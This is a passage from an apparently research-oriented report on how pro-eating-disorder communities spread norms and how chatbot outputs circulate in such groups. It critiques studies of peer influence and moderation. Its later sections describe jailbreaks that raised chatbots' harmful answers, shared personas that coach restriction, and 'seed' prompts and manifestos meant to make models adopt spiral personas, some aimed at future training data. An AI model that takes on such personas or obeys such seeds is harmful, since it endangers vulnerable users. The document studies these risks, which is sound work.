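Members' reports may also be untrue. Boero and Pascoe observed that what people say they do with their bodies often differs from what they do. This could make normalisation worse. If several members of Leah's group exaggerate how strictly they eat, the evening readers will see a norm that nobody follows, and anyone who tries to match it may end up stricter than the people she is copying. None of these studies tested this possibility, which would require asking members privately what they eat and comparing their answers with their posts.

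Reposting spreads material without any conversation. In *Examining the Pro-Eating Disorders Community on Twitter*, Sukunesan, Huynh and Sharp (2021) collected 54,506 posts that carried one prominent pro-eating-disorder hashtag between 2015 and 2018. Reposts made up 75% of the activity. More than 90% of the 11,620 accounts posted six times or fewer, so the membership changed constantly while similar material kept circulating.

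Wang, Brede and colleagues found that reposts made up 30% of what pro-eating-disorder users posted. This is much lower than the figure from Sukunesan and colleagues, who counted only tweets with the hashtag rather than each user's past tweets on any subject. Recovery users reposted less, at 21%, and replied to other people more often. An evaluator who follows accounts would lose track of most of them within a few posts, so it may be better to follow copies of the same text or image.

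### Losing contact with other views

A group can more easily make strict dieting seem ordinary if its members rarely hear from anyone who disagrees. Wang, Brede and colleagues tested how separate two opposed communities were on Twitter. They started with people who mentioned an eating disorder in their profiles, added the accounts connected to them, and kept 6,169 users who had discussed eating disorders. An algorithm that grouped these users by the topics of their hashtags found two clusters, one of 5,708 people who mostly posted pro-eating-disorder material and one of 461 who mostly posted about recovery and mental health.

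The team then examined who replied to or mentioned whom, which the algorithm had not used. Of 11,056 links between users, only 367, or about 3%, ran between the two communities. On a scale where 0 means people mix at random and 1 means every link stays within a community, the network scored 0.88. The few messages between the communities were more negative than those within each one, so contact between them often involved conflict.

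The comparison by Lerman and colleagues is much larger, with 2.6 million tweets from 557,000 users. They linked users who had reposted each other, then used a standard algorithm, the Louvain method, to find groups with more links inside them than chance would produce. This gave 402 communities. GPT-4 then summarised 200 random posts from each of the large ones. Four of the ten largest promoted eating disorders, including one with many posts in Spanish and another with posts in Portuguese. Their members mostly reposted people in the same community or in the other three. A fifth community, which criticised these four, had links to them and to other groups, but too few to connect the four well with the others.

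Reddit banned several pro-eating-disorder forums in 2018, and volunteer moderators enforce rules in the rest. Lerman and colleagues mapped 1,950 Reddit forums by how often users of one forum mentioned another, and found that eating-disorder forums had many links to forums about weight loss, fitness and mental health. On TikTok, which blocks some searches, recovery hashtags often appeared alongside hashtags for body positivity. Twitter, in contrast, had a dense cluster of hashtags that glorified extreme thinness and self-harm. Yet people vented and received comfort on all three platforms. The researchers conclude that weak moderation lets harmful echo chambers grow, and that stronger moderation can prevent this without destroying support.

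That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison cannot establish it. The Twitter map links people, while the Reddit map links whole forums, so a forum that appears well connected might still contain members who never leave it. The team had no data on who interacted with whom on TikTok. The platforms also differ in many ways besides moderation, including their users and how they recommend posts. A before-and-after study of one platform that changed its rules would be better evidence.

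The main limitation of these networks is that they show contact between people but not its effects on health. The segregation could reflect homophily, influence or both. Neither team had clinical information about the people in its data, and Lerman and colleagues state that they have no evidence that joining such conversations causes or worsens an illness. The data also omit people who read but never post. In Leah's group, that would exclude many of the evening readers, whose exposure is the hardest to detect in other ways.

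### The radicalisation model

Lerman and colleagues (2023) explain these steps with a theory first developed for terrorism and violent extremism. Its three elements are need, narrative and network. A person who feels humiliated or worthless needs to matter again. A narrative justifies extreme behaviour as the way to matter, and a network of like-minded people confirms the narrative and keeps out other views. In an eating-disorder community, distress about one's body could create the need. The narrative would be that extreme thinness is an achievement worth suffering for, and the network would reward progress and comfort those who struggle.

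The model connects findings that researchers had usually studied separately. In the model, emotional support and harmful advice occur together because the support keeps people in contact with the narrative. The model also predicts a feedback loop in which members see extreme material, post more of it and draw in others. The team argues that even a small reduction in exposure could therefore have large effects later. The same process could support recovery if the group's narrative were different.

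One objection is that the word "radicalisation" stigmatises people who are ill and not violent. The team replies that researchers already apply the model to non-violent movements such as conspiracy groups. A more serious problem for an evaluator is that the data do not test the process the model describes. The team infers a need for significance from posts about body goals, and infers a network partly from the ratio of followers to accounts followed, which they call weak evidence. They collected no information about what members believed before joining.

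A proper test would follow newcomers and compare them with similar people who found the group but stayed away. If the model is right, the newcomers' posts should become more extreme and their contacts narrower after they join. If they were already as extreme on their first day, homophily would be a better explanation. The behaviour that Boero and Pascoe saw on MySpace also does not fit the model neatly, because a group that drives newcomers away will not grow by drawing them in, although it may become more extreme as less committed members leave.

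### Questioning a model of the community

Researchers who want to know what a community believes usually need people who understand its jargon to label its posts. In *Characterizing Eating Disorders Online Communities with Large Language Models*, Chu, Karnati and colleagues (2024) instead further trained Llama 2, an open-weight language model, on 1.6 million tweets from the same Twitter data. The tweets came from five named groups of communities, such as "eating disorder" and "keto and diet". They then gave the model the name of a group and one of 26 topics, and asked it to write a tweet as that community would. They generated 100 tweets for each combination of group and topic and had GPT-4 judge whether the tweets were harmful.

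GPT-4 judged 70.5% of the tweets for the eating-disorder group harmful. For the other four groups, the share ranged from 39.5% for keto and diet to 49.2% for body image. The tweets were synthetic, and the team chose their topics partly because they might be harmful or distressing, so these shares do not estimate how many real posts are harmful or how many members hold harmful views.

The team also asked an expert to review 200 of the synthetic tweets. GPT-4 agreed with the expert on 69% of them. It flagged 84% of the tweets the expert considered harmful and 33% of those the expert considered harmless. These figures are consistent only if the expert considered roughly one tweet in eight harmful, so most of GPT-4's flags in the sample must have been false alarms. The gap between the eating-disorder group and the others is therefore more informative than the 70.5% figure.

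The gap may come only partly from what the model learned about the community. Llama 2 already had associations with the words "eating disorder" before this training, so it would be useful to give the same prompts to the original model. The team also removed hashtags and online slang from the tweets before training, which must have discarded some of the insider language they wanted the model to learn. Their eating-disorder group included critics of pro-eating-disorder content, though they supplied only about 3% of its tweets.

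The method may still help evaluators find topics to examine without quoting vulnerable people's posts. It can also help testers write more realistic prompts, since a request in a community's own words may get a different reply from one in plain English. Before relying on the method to measure attitudes, researchers should check the model's answers against those of real members. They should also keep the model private, because it produces the material that moderators try to remove.

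### How communities adapt to moderation

Platforms often begin moderating this content by blocking words. Instagram banned searches for some pro-eating-disorder hashtags and put warnings on others, and users responded by changing the spellings. *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities* (Chancellor and colleagues, 2016) examined what followed, using 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), posts with the altered spellings mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts in the wider community.

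The bans may have pushed people towards darker subjects. Or the most unwell members may have been the most determined to keep posting, in which case the bans only revealed an existing difference. Either way, a monitor with a fixed list of words would have recorded a fall in activity when much of it had just moved. Updating the list helps only up to a point. Flow Journal's *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) reports that some users later stopped using hashtags or other textual clues altogether.

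Removing accounts also leaves material behind. Sukunesan and colleagues found reposts still on Twitter after it had acted against the original accounts, and one user whom Twitter had barred for two months returned under the same name. All 14 MySpace groups that Boero and Pascoe studied eventually disappeared from public view. MySpace closed some, while others moved to different sites or became private under vaguer names. Public data cannot show how many members moved and how many stopped taking part.

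Pressure may even make a community harder to reach. In *Online networks of eating-disorder websites*, Casilli, Pailler and Tubaro (2013) mapped the links between French sites in March 2010 and March 2012. They found 559 sites the first time and 593 the second, but only 296 appeared in both years. Those 296 had more links than other sites and tended to connect their immediate neighbours rather than separate clusters. With fewer sites in the middle of the network, a health message would have had fewer routes from one cluster to another. In a blog post about the project, Casilli called this a "toothpaste tube effect".

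The study makes a good case that a stable total can hide a changing structure, but a weaker case that censorship caused the change. It had no comparison network free from pressure, and small websites close for many reasons. The bans on Tumblr and Pinterest that prompted the article came in February and March 2012, just as the researchers made their second map, so they could hardly have caused what it showed. The researchers suggest that bloggers anticipated restrictions, which is possible but untested. According to CNRS, the French national research centre, Casilli and Tubaro also campaigned against a French ban, which legislators eventually dropped.

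These results contradict those of Lerman and colleagues less than they seem to. A ban could make a platform safer for people who have never seen such content while leaving existing members more isolated elsewhere. To see both effects, an evaluator would have to measure exposure among ordinary users and follow the people who leave. Those who leave also have a claim to fair treatment. In *Conformity of Eating Disorders through Content Moderation*, Feuston, Taylor and Piper (2020) spent two years observing and interviewing people with eating disorders about how moderation affected them. They note that platforms do not treat all expressions of mental illness equally.

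Automated moderation can repeat this unfairness. Lerman and colleagues (2023) found that a standard toxicity detector often flagged the Twitter community that criticised pro-eating-disorder content, because its members swore and insulted people. Polite advice to eat less would be much less likely to be flagged. Classifiers that the researchers trained on the text of harmful tweets did better, with an accuracy of about 87%, but half of the test tweets were harmful. If only 100 of every 10,000 posts were harmful, and the classifier were equally accurate on harmful and harmless posts, it would catch 87 harmful posts and wrongly flag 1,287 harmless ones. A moderator who deleted every flagged post would mostly delete harmless ones, possibly including requests for help.

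Some alternatives to removal try to keep people within reach of help. The Georgia Tech researchers suggest leaving the terms searchable but showing links to help organisations, or offering recovery-related terms in the search box. Wang, Brede and colleagues propose showing recovery content to people on the edge of a pro-eating-disorder community and reserving warnings or bans for those at its centre. This may be difficult, because in their own data messages between the pro-eating-disorder and recovery communities were already more hostile than messages within them. Bickham and colleagues found that pairs of users whose first exchange was negative rarely became mostly positive later, so a badly received first message might be hard to recover from. They recommend encouraging supportive replies early in a thread, but their evidence is correlational and none of these studies tested the intervention.

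## Judging how much of the harm is peer influence

If a survey found that most of Leah's group had begun to eat very strictly, the thread would be an obvious possible cause. Maps of reposts and replies cannot show whether it was the cause. Several teams have measured both eating and contact with peers. The most useful of their studies for an evaluator is about television.

### Television at second hand in Fiji

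Broadcast television reached Fiji's indigenous population only in the mid-1990s, and in 2007 some remote areas still had no electricity. *Social network media exposure and adolescent eating pathology in Fiji* (Becker, Fay and colleagues, 2011) used this uneven access to compare a girl's own exposure to television with that of the people around her. The study recruited 523 ethnic Fijian girls aged 15 to 20 from all 12 secondary schools in one region, and 503 gave complete enough answers to analyse.

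The girls filled in the Eating Disorder Examination Questionnaire, which is scored from 0 to 6, with higher scores for more severe symptoms. The team also measured media exposure in four ways. The two direct measures were how many evenings a week a girl mostly spent watching television or videos, and how many of four kinds of electronic media her household had. The two indirect measures were how many evenings her parents watched, and "social network media exposure". For the last measure, each girl estimated how many of her closest friends, and how many girls at her school, had a television, video deck or DVD player at home. The team averaged her two answers, each given on a scale from 1 ("none of them") to 4 ("all of them").

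This average is a rough estimate of how much television could reach a girl through other people. It does not measure what friends watched or what they said about it.

Becker and colleagues put all four measures into one statistical model, along with age, body mass index, school location and other signs of contact with Western culture, such as overseas travel. Of the four, only social network media exposure still predicted symptoms. Its odds ratio for a score in the top quarter of the sample was 1.60, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 2.23.

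The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A girl with a 25% chance of a top-quarter score has odds of 0.25/0.75, or 0.33. One more point on the exposure scale, such as answering "all" instead of "most" to both questions, multiplies those odds by 1.60 to give 0.53, a probability of about 35%. The ends of the interval would give 28% and 43%. A top-quarter score is not a diagnosis, although in interviews with some of the girls, high scorers were more impaired by their eating.

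A study of direct exposure alone would probably have missed this. A girl's own viewing, analyzed without the other measures, had an odds ratio of 1.06 per evening, with an interval that included 1, the value for no association. Household access had a borderline association by itself, which disappeared in the full model. Spillover may be the reason, because such a study counts a girl with no television as unexposed even if all her friends have one and pass on what they see. The evening readers in Leah's group would likewise count as unexposed in a study that recorded only chatbot conversations.

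The association was modest. In a second model, which used the whole range of symptom scores, each extra point of exposure was associated with 0.15 more points on the questionnaire. The expected difference between "none" and "all" is therefore 0.45 points, less than half the standard deviation among the girls.

The team surveyed everyone once, so the order of events is uncertain. Girls who already worried about their weight might have chosen friends with televisions. But as Becker and colleagues point out, those girls could hardly have affected how many of their schoolmates owned one. This is the study's best defence against reverse causation, but it doesn't cover the half of the measure that is about closest friends, and the paper reports only the average of the two halves.

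Differences between schools are harder to dismiss. The share of girls with a television at home ranged from 7.7% in one school to 85.5% in another, and these schools probably differed in many other ways. The model included urban location but not family income. The paper also doesn't mention adjusting for similarities among girls at the same school, so the true uncertainty may be greater than the interval suggests.

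The researchers also tested a possible mechanism, that friends pass on the media's ideals of appearance. When they added a score for how far each girl had adopted those ideals, the odds ratio fell from 1.60 to 1.47. The fall fits that explanation, but most of the association remained. Frank comments about body size are common and acceptable in Fiji, so friends may pass on such ideals more easily there than elsewhere.

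### Weight change in a Reddit community

The Fijian survey collected data at a single point in time, whereas Feldhege, Moessner and Bauer (2021), in *Detrimental Effects of Online Pro–Eating Disorder Communities on Weight Loss*, followed the same people over time. Members of one pro-eating-disorder community on Reddit could display their height, current weight and desired weight beside their usernames, and update them whenever they liked. The team collected these details for 15 months, until Reddit banned the community in November 2018. Of the 5,372 users who displayed them, 4,101 gave only one measurement, so the team could not measure any change. The final sample was 1,170 users.

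A user with average activity and an average starting weight lost 0.087 BMI points a week. Users who posted and commented more lost weight faster, and even those who were already underweight lost some. The paper also reports that users with low activity were predicted to gain weight, which would suggest that being less active was protective.

That last prediction looks like an artefact. Users wrote an average of 7.7 posts and comments a week, but the standard deviation was about 30 because a few people wrote hundreds. Someone who wrote nothing was therefore only about a quarter of a standard deviation below average, and the published coefficients still predict a loss of about 0.057 BMI points a week for that person. The equation predicts a gain only if the number of posts is negative. The difference between a silent member and a typical one is much smaller than the paper's description suggests,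 and a small number of extremely active users may account for much of the trend.

Activity might also be a sign of determination. People who most want to lose weight may both post more and lose more, with or without the group's encouragement. Feldhege and colleagues cite earlier research that found the same link between activity and weight loss in ordinary weight-loss communities. Their own study had no comparison group of similar people outside the community, so they could not estimate how much weight members would have lost anyway.

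The figures for desired weight are closer to a test of normalisation. Members' goals fell slightly, by an average of about 0.014 BMI points a week. If people learn their goals from the group, the most active members should have lowered theirs fastest, but adding activity to the model did not improve its predictions. Members with higher goals tended to lower them and those with lower goals tended to raise them, which the researchers suggest shows the community moving towards a shared norm. But people whose first figure is unusually high or low tend to report something closer to the average later, even when nobody influences them.

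Feldhege and colleagues write that their results "strongly support" the harmful effects of taking part, but they also acknowledge that an observational study cannot establish causation. The second statement is more accurate. The study does show that members were losing weight, some of them dangerously, which is a good reason to offer them help whatever the cause.

### What one visit to a website can do

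It is also hard to tell cause from effect in surveys of website users. For *Disordered Eating in a Digital Age* (2012), Peebles, Wilson and colleagues gave the questionnaire used in Fiji to 1,291 adults who visited pro-eating-disorder websites. Heavy users, who had visited at least daily for a year or more, averaged 4.89, compared with 4.0 for light users. About 61% of respondents said they had at some point tried a new weight-loss or purging method after using the sites.

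On average, though, they first visited such a site at about 19, and said their eating disorder had begun at about 14. The sites cannot have caused an illness that was already there, but they may have prolonged it or made it worse. The most unwell people may also have visited most often.

Experiments avoid this uncertainty by randomly assigning what people see. In one, researchers built a mock pro-anorexia website and randomly assigned 235 female undergraduates to view it, a fashion site with average-sized models, or a home décor site. Those who saw the pro-anorexia site were in a worse mood afterwards and thought of themselves as heavier. They also expected to exercise more and to think more about their weight in the near future. Homophily cannot explain these differences, because the women did not choose which site they saw.

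These are effects on feelings and expectations after one viewing. The experiment did not measure what the women ate afterward. It also didn't involve a group that could reply to them or reward them for dieting, so it is better evidence about exposure to the material than about belonging to a community.

Reviews of the wider research have found mixed but mostly worrying results. *The Effects of Viewing Pro-Eating Disorder Websites* reviewed seven studies. In three of them, viewers dieted and exercised more than comparison groups, and two of those three suggested that viewing was the cause. One study found that viewers were less likely to binge or purge, so evaluators can't assume that exposure worsens every symptom. A 2016 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of several studies) by Rodgers, Lowy and colleagues also linked exposure to more dieting. According to Feldhege and colleagues, it is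 unclear whether these effects last.

### Eating disorders among Finnish classmates

Long-term evidence on diagnosed illness comes from a very different setting, Finnish schools. In *Transmission of Mental Disorders in Adolescent Peer Networks*, Alho, Gutvilig and colleagues (2024) linked school and health registers, so they did not have to rely on self-reports. They followed 666,376 people who had no recorded mental disorder when they finished ninth grade, at about 16, for up to 18 years. They asked whether those who had a classmate with a diagnosis were more likely to receive the same diagnosis later.

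For eating disorders, the hazard ratio was 1.10 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.19) for people with one diagnosed classmate and 1.29 (1.03 to 1.63) for those with more than one. A hazard ratio compares the rates at which new cases appear, so 1.10 means a rate 10% higher. The 1.29 estimate is imprecise because only 75 people with more than one diagnosed classmate later received a diagnosis themselves.

These figures allow a rough answer to the question of how much harm peers could account for. Of the 7,333 people later diagnosed with an eating disorder, 743 had one diagnosed classmate and 75 had more than one. If the whole association were causal, the number of cases due to those classmates would be:

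743 × (0.10 / 1.10) + 75 × (0.29 / 1.29) ≈ 84

That is about 1% of the total, or 2% using the upper ends of both intervals. The calculation leaves out classmates with undiagnosed illness, friends in other classes and people met online, so the share could be higher in a group like Leah's, whose members meet to talk about food and weight. Still, it shows that peer influence can be real and explain only a small part of an illness in the general population.

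The Finnish design reduces the problem of homophily because pupils mostly attend the nearest school and do not choose their classmates, with exceptions such as music classes that select by aptitude. Alho and colleagues say that because the hazard ratios are so small, they cannot rule out that an unmeasured difference between classes or families explains the result.

Diagnoses can also increase without any increase in illness. Alho and colleagues consider it plausible that someone who sees a classmate receive treatment may become more willing to ask for help, and a doctor then records an illness that was already there. An evaluator who counted those diagnoses as harm would be mistaking a benefit for a harm. An evaluator who relied on clinic records would make the same mistake if a chatbot encouraged people to see a doctor.

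A follow-up gives some support to this explanation, though it did not include eating disorders. *Risk of Mental Disorders in Adolescence Associated with Peers' Diagnoses* (Alho, Gutvilig et al., 2026) studied 604,819 Finns and compared schoolmates with neighbours of the same age. For mood, anxiety and related disorders, peers' diagnoses were associated with a person's own risk mainly among schoolmates. The association weakened when the researchers counted only recent diagnoses, which are more likely to mean that the peer still had symptoms. They think this fits reduced stigma better than the spread of symptoms. The association was strongest in upper secondary schools, to which pupils apply, so part of it may reflect which pupils attend which school.

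### Influence, homophily and shared environment

Leah's companions might also all diet strictly because of a shared environment, meaning something outside the thread that affects them all, such as a sports team with weigh-ins or a popular video that recommends fasting. Influence, homophily and a shared environment can all operate at once, and a study that accounts for one may not account for the others.

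Research on schools shows that a shared environment can appear to have a large effect. In *The influence of school on whether girls develop eating disorders*, Bould, De Stavola and colleagues (2016) examined the records of 55,059 girls in Stockholm County, 2.4% of whom received a diagnosis or attended a specialist clinic between the ages of 16 and 20. Holding a girl's own background constant, they estimated that the average girl's risk was 1.3% at a school where a quarter of pupils were girls and a quarter had a parent with education beyond high school, and 3.3% at a school where both shares were three-quarters.

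Influence among pupils could produce that gap, but so could a school's expectations about achievement, eating or exercise. Bould and colleagues mention both possibilities but could not tell them apart. Differences between schools made up only 2.9% of the variation in risk that remained after the researchers accounted for the girls' backgrounds.

Following people over time lets a researcher check whether a friend's behaviour changed first, but this usually isn't enough to establish peer influence. Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas explained why in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (2011). A trait that the researcher has not measured may both draw people together and affect what they do later. A friend's past behaviour is then a clue to the friend's trait, and so to the person's own. It will therefore predict the person's future behaviour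 even if neither influences the other.

An invented example shows how strong the illusion can be. Suppose half the girls in a school are preoccupied with weight. In any given month, each preoccupied girl has a 60% chance of dieting strictly and each of the others has a 20% chance. Friends are always of the same type, but nobody influences anybody. A researcher who cannot see the types selects girls who were not dieting in January and looks at them again in June:

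| Friend in January | Chance that the girl is preoccupied | Chance that she diets in June |
|---|---|---|
| Dieting | 60% | 44% |
| Not dieting | 20% | 28% |

The girls with dieting friends are much more likely to start dieting. The odds ratio is about 2.0, larger than the one in Fiji, yet none of the difference is due to influence. The researcher has accounted for each girl's earlier behaviour by choosing only girls who were not dieting in January, but that does not help enough, because one month's eating reveals little about a lasting trait.

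Shalizi and Thomas showed that the usual data fit either peer influence or similar people seeking each other out, unless researchers measure the relevant traits or make assumptions they cannot check. For an online eating disorder community, those traits would include how ill people were before they joined and what they hoped to find there, which posts seldom reveal. The paper did not show that influence is weak or rare.

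Ethan Cohen-Cole and Jason Fletcher showed a related failure with real data in *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches* (2008). They applied a standard method for finding contagion to a survey of American adolescents. Acne and height appeared to spread between friends, although having a tall friend does not make anyone taller. When the researchers adjusted for the environments that friends shared, the effects shrank and were no longer statistically significant. This does not prove that earlier findings about obesity or smoking were wrong, but it gives evaluators a simple check. They can test whether a method that finds dieting spreading through a group also finds height spreading. If it does, the dieting result needs better support.

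The choice of statistical model can determine whether a study finds peer influence. Högberg and Bortes (2026), in *Stress contagion in school*, studied whether Swedish pupils catch stress from their classmates. They ran 9,240 reasonable versions of the analysis, varying the type of model, the measure of stress and the pupils included. About 80% gave a positive effect, but most of the effects were small and not statistically significant, and their sign tended to differ between some types of model. A team that ran only one version could have reported contagion or no contagion in good faith. Studies of disordered eating involve the same choices, although this study looked at stress and measured it with a single question.

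The short experiments are the best at distinguishing between the three explanations, although they measure the least. Pupils mostly did not choose their classmates in the Finnish study or their schoolmates in the Fiji study, so homophily is a weaker objection to those studies than a shared environment. Both objections could apply to the Reddit study, because members chose the community and may have followed the same trends elsewhere. Some study designs can separate the explanations by controlling who is exposed, but none of the studies of online eating disorder communities described so far has used such a design for a whole group.

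### Inaccurate answers and missing people

Even a design that handled all three explanations would depend on accurate measurements. In the survey by Peebles and colleagues, 227 people, about 16% of respondents, admitted to lying. Most had lied about their age, but 70 of those who remained in the sample had lied about their weight. The team removed the answers people admitted were false, but could not identify lies that people didn't admit. Feldhege and colleagues excluded impossible entries, such as those showing that a user grew five centimetres in a day. They also cite evidence that women with eating disorders tend to report their weight more accurately than others do, so the averages may be more accurate than these examples suggest.

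A subtler error arises when one person reports both the exposure and the outcome. The girls in Fiji reported their own symptoms and guessed how many of their schoolmates had a television. A girl who thinks a lot about appearance may notice television more and give a higher estimate. The guesses correlated at only 0.36 with the actual level of ownership in each school. Becker and colleagues argue that a girl's perception is itself relevant, which is fair, because a norm can affect people who are mistaken about it. But an evaluator would still want to know whether changing peers' real behaviour would change the outcome.

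People also leave, and those who leave differ from those who stay. *Estimating Determinants of Attrition in Eating Disorder Communities on Twitter* followed users who had named an eating disorder in their profiles. Half had stopped posting within six months of creating their accounts. Users who expressed more positive emotions were more likely to leave, as were those trying to recover. Users at the centre of the network tended to stay longer.

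Such selective dropout can make a group look as if it is radicalising its members when nobody has changed. Suppose a community has 50 members who are trying to recover and 50 who are not. If 30 of the first group and 10 of the second leave, the share who are not trying to recover rises from 50% to 67%. A monitor sampling the community's posts before and after would record a worsening norm. The remaining members would see more extreme material, which could still harm them, but the shift would not be evidence that the group had already changed anyone.

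The bias can also be in the opposite direction, because someone who becomes too ill to post, or goes into hospital, disappears from the data just when the harm is greatest. In the Reddit study, about three-quarters of the users who displayed their weight did so only once. Nobody knows whether they recovered, became more ill or lost interest, so the direction of the error is unknown.

The Twitter study also estimates that emotions cause people to leave or stay. It substitutes the average emotions of the accounts a user followed for the user's own, using them as an instrumental variable. This works only if those accounts affect the user's decision solely through the user's emotions. That is doubtful in a community where people support one another, because someone might stay for the sake of an unhappy friend. The warning about biased samples does not depend on this estimate, since it requires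 only that those who leave differ from those who stay.

### Grading the claims

An evaluator has to decide how much peer influence to assume before any chatbot study exists to settle the question. Chung and colleagues reviewed research on adolescents' eating and social media and concluded that the studies they found do not help explain real changes in diet in groups of peers. But they mention a study of English university students in which beliefs about how other Facebook users ate predicted what the students ate. The grades in the table refer to causal claims unless the claim is worded as an association.

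| Claim | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing a pro-eating-disorder website can worsen mood and body image for a short time | Well supported | Random assignment, though mostly with students and one viewing |
| Heavier users of pro-eating-disorder websites have more severe symptoms on average | Well supported as an association | Large survey by Peebles and colleagues, but the illness usually came first |
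| Media can affect the eating of people who do not use them, through their friends | Plausible | The Fiji survey separated the two exposures, but only at one point in time |
| A classmate's eating disorder raises the risk of developing one | Plausible, with a small effect | Alho and colleagues studied mostly assigned classes, but diagnoses may reflect help-seeking |
| Taking part in a pro-eating-disorder community makes members lose more weight | Plausible | Feldhege and colleagues recorded weight loss but had no comparison group |
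| Groups make their members' weight goals more extreme | Weakly supported | Goals fell slightly, but no faster among active members |
| Chatbot advice changes how people eat when they meet it only through others | Untested | No study described so far has measured it |

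## Finding model outputs that are passed around in groups

Before anyone can test whether chatbot advice affects people who meet it only through others, they have to find that advice in a group. It can get there by four routes:

- A member reposts an output, such as a screenshot of a meal plan.
- Members share a prompt or persona, and each uses it to generate new outputs.
- A chatbot, or an account that posts generated material, takes part in the group.
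- Many members separately ask a model similar questions and get similar answers.

Leah's group has used at least two of these routes, since she posted a screenshot and several companions copied her prompt. A researcher can match copies of a screenshot, but a shared prompt produces new text every time, and answers that people read privately may leave no trace in the group.

### Reposted outputs

The best-known early evidence is a 2023 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Its researchers wrote 20 text prompts, drawing on eating-disorder research and forum posts, and gave them to ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Snapchat's My AI. They then repeated the prompts with jailbreaks, wording meant to get around a model's safeguards. They also gave 20 image prompts to three image generators.

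| Test in June 2023 | Responses | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, plain prompts | 60 | 14 (23%) |
| Chatbots, prompts with jailbreaks | 60 | 40 (67%) |
| Image generators | 60 | 19 (32%) |
| Total | 180 | 73 (41%) |

The overall figure of 41% combines ordinary requests with deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards, and it averages over products that differed widely. My AI gave no harmful answers to the ordinary requests, while Bard gave harmful answers to half of them. The companies have since replaced the models that produced these results.

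The chatbots attached a warning to 94% of their harmful answers and advised the user to see a professional. But people who share an answer can crop the warning out of a screenshot, and they will probably omit it if they retype the plan. A test that gives a model credit for its warnings may therefore overstate how well they protect later readers.

The researchers also examined an eating-disorder forum with more than 500,000 users and found members posting restrictive meal plans, at least one of them from ChatGPT. In a thread about AI thinspiration, members uploaded generated images, recommended tools, shared the keywords they had used and urged others to post their own results. This closely resembles the comparison of plans in Leah's group. The report doesn't give the number of posts or participants, and the user count is for the whole forum, not the thread's audience.

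*Character Flaws*, a 2025 investigation by Graphika, a company that maps online networks, gives more recent examples. A member of an eating-disorder community on X described using ChatGPT to generate restrictive meal plans, and a member of a self-harm community shared a conversation with a chatbot that played a character. Graphika found that people who build such chatbots often publish their conversations, which lets others read them without using the chatbot. Its clearest examples of this come from sexual role-play communities. In an eating-disorder group, people who only read such conversations would be exposed indirectly, like the evening readers.

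Newer evidence about AI thinspiration comes mostly from reporting on ordinary social media feeds. SmarterArticles' *AI Models and Body Image* (2026) recounts a BBC interview with Mia Perumal, a student who has recovered from an eating disorder. Over the past year, she had noticed more and more very thin AI-generated people in her feeds, and had seen girls as young as 12 ask in the comments how to get such a body. This is one person's impression, retold by a blog, but it suggests that researchers could count comments that treat a generated body as achievable.

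Groups may also select which images spread. Winecoff and Klyman cite earlier research that found thinspiration posts emphasising sexualisation were more likely to attract high engagement. If generated images follow the same pattern, members could easily produce many of them and circulate whichever get the most attention.

Research on how the images affect people is at an early stage. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a small number of studies, including one of 600 Pakistani students. Those who saw more AI-generated content tended to have lower self-esteem and to be less satisfied with their bodies. This correlation doesn't show whether the exposure came first, or whether the students saw the content through friends, advertisements or their own prompts.

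### Shared prompts and personas

A persona is a set of written instructions that gives a chatbot a character. On sites such as Character.AI, one user writes the instructions and anyone else can talk to the resulting chatbot. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph) puts the site's audience at more than 20 million people a month.

Graphika found that eating-disorder and self-harm communities were early adopters of these tools. Members used Tumblr and X to explain how to build personas and what to use them for. Some personas act as companions that praise restriction and claim to be restricting too. Others act as coaches that insult and threaten the user into eating less. Members discussed the coaches more widely than the companions. Futurism reporters found pro-anorexia personas on Character.AI that a test account with its age set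 to 16 could access.

When Leah's companions copy her prompt, they leave out facts about her that might have made the model more cautious. Sharing a persona also passes on its harmful instructions, so the model will already have instructions to encourage restriction even if a new user discloses nothing and types only a greeting. A safety test of the model without those instructions would not cover this.

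The number of people who use these personas is harder to estimate. Graphika reports more than 3,000 chats for one coach, more than 5,000 for another and more than 15,000 for a third persona that bullied users, but one person can start many chats, and some may have come from reporters or researchers. Graphika counted over 10,000 personas that sexualised minors and at most 50 violent extremist ones on any platform, but it gives no total for eating disorder personas. Its findings are not fully independent of Winecoff and Klyman's interviews, since two of their 15 experts were a Graphika director and a former Graphika analyst.

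### The spiral personas of 2025

No study of eating disorders has traced a persona from one person to the next. The most detailed description of such copying concerns people who came to believe they had awakened a conscious being in a chatbot. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez read hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts. The personas these people's chatbots adopted had much in common, including a quasi-religious interest in spirals, so Lopez called them spiral personas.

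Users copied two main kinds of text. "Seeds" were short prompts meant to make any chatbot adopt a character of this type. "Spores" were stored descriptions of one particular character, which let a user bring it back in a new conversation or on another company's model. Users also posted long manifestos, some intended for the training data of later models.

Typically, the character appeared while the user was talking to GPT-4o, then a popular ChatGPT model. In the few full conversations that Lopez could find, the user had often started with a seed found online. The user then introduced the character on Reddit forums about AI sentience, and the account's posts shifted from its earlier interests to text that the chatbot had written. Many users later published seeds or opened their own forums, chat servers and websites. They also recreated their characters on other companies' models, often at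 the chatbot's suggestion. Anyone who read the posts could then copy a seed and start the same process.

Users had begun posting frequently across many subreddits (Reddit's topic forums), and Lopez writes that those meant for human discussion quickly shut the posts down. Lopez doesn't say whether moderators recognised the personas or just removed what looked like spam. Users often responded by opening their own forums, much as some pro-eating-disorder groups moved elsewhere because of moderation.

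Seeds seem to work to some extent. When Lopez tried a few on the newer GPT-5, about half the attempts produced a similar character. This was an informal check with no comparison prompts and no independent judge. A better test would mix seeds with other mystical prompts of the same length, run them on several models, and have raters score the replies without knowing which prompt produced them.

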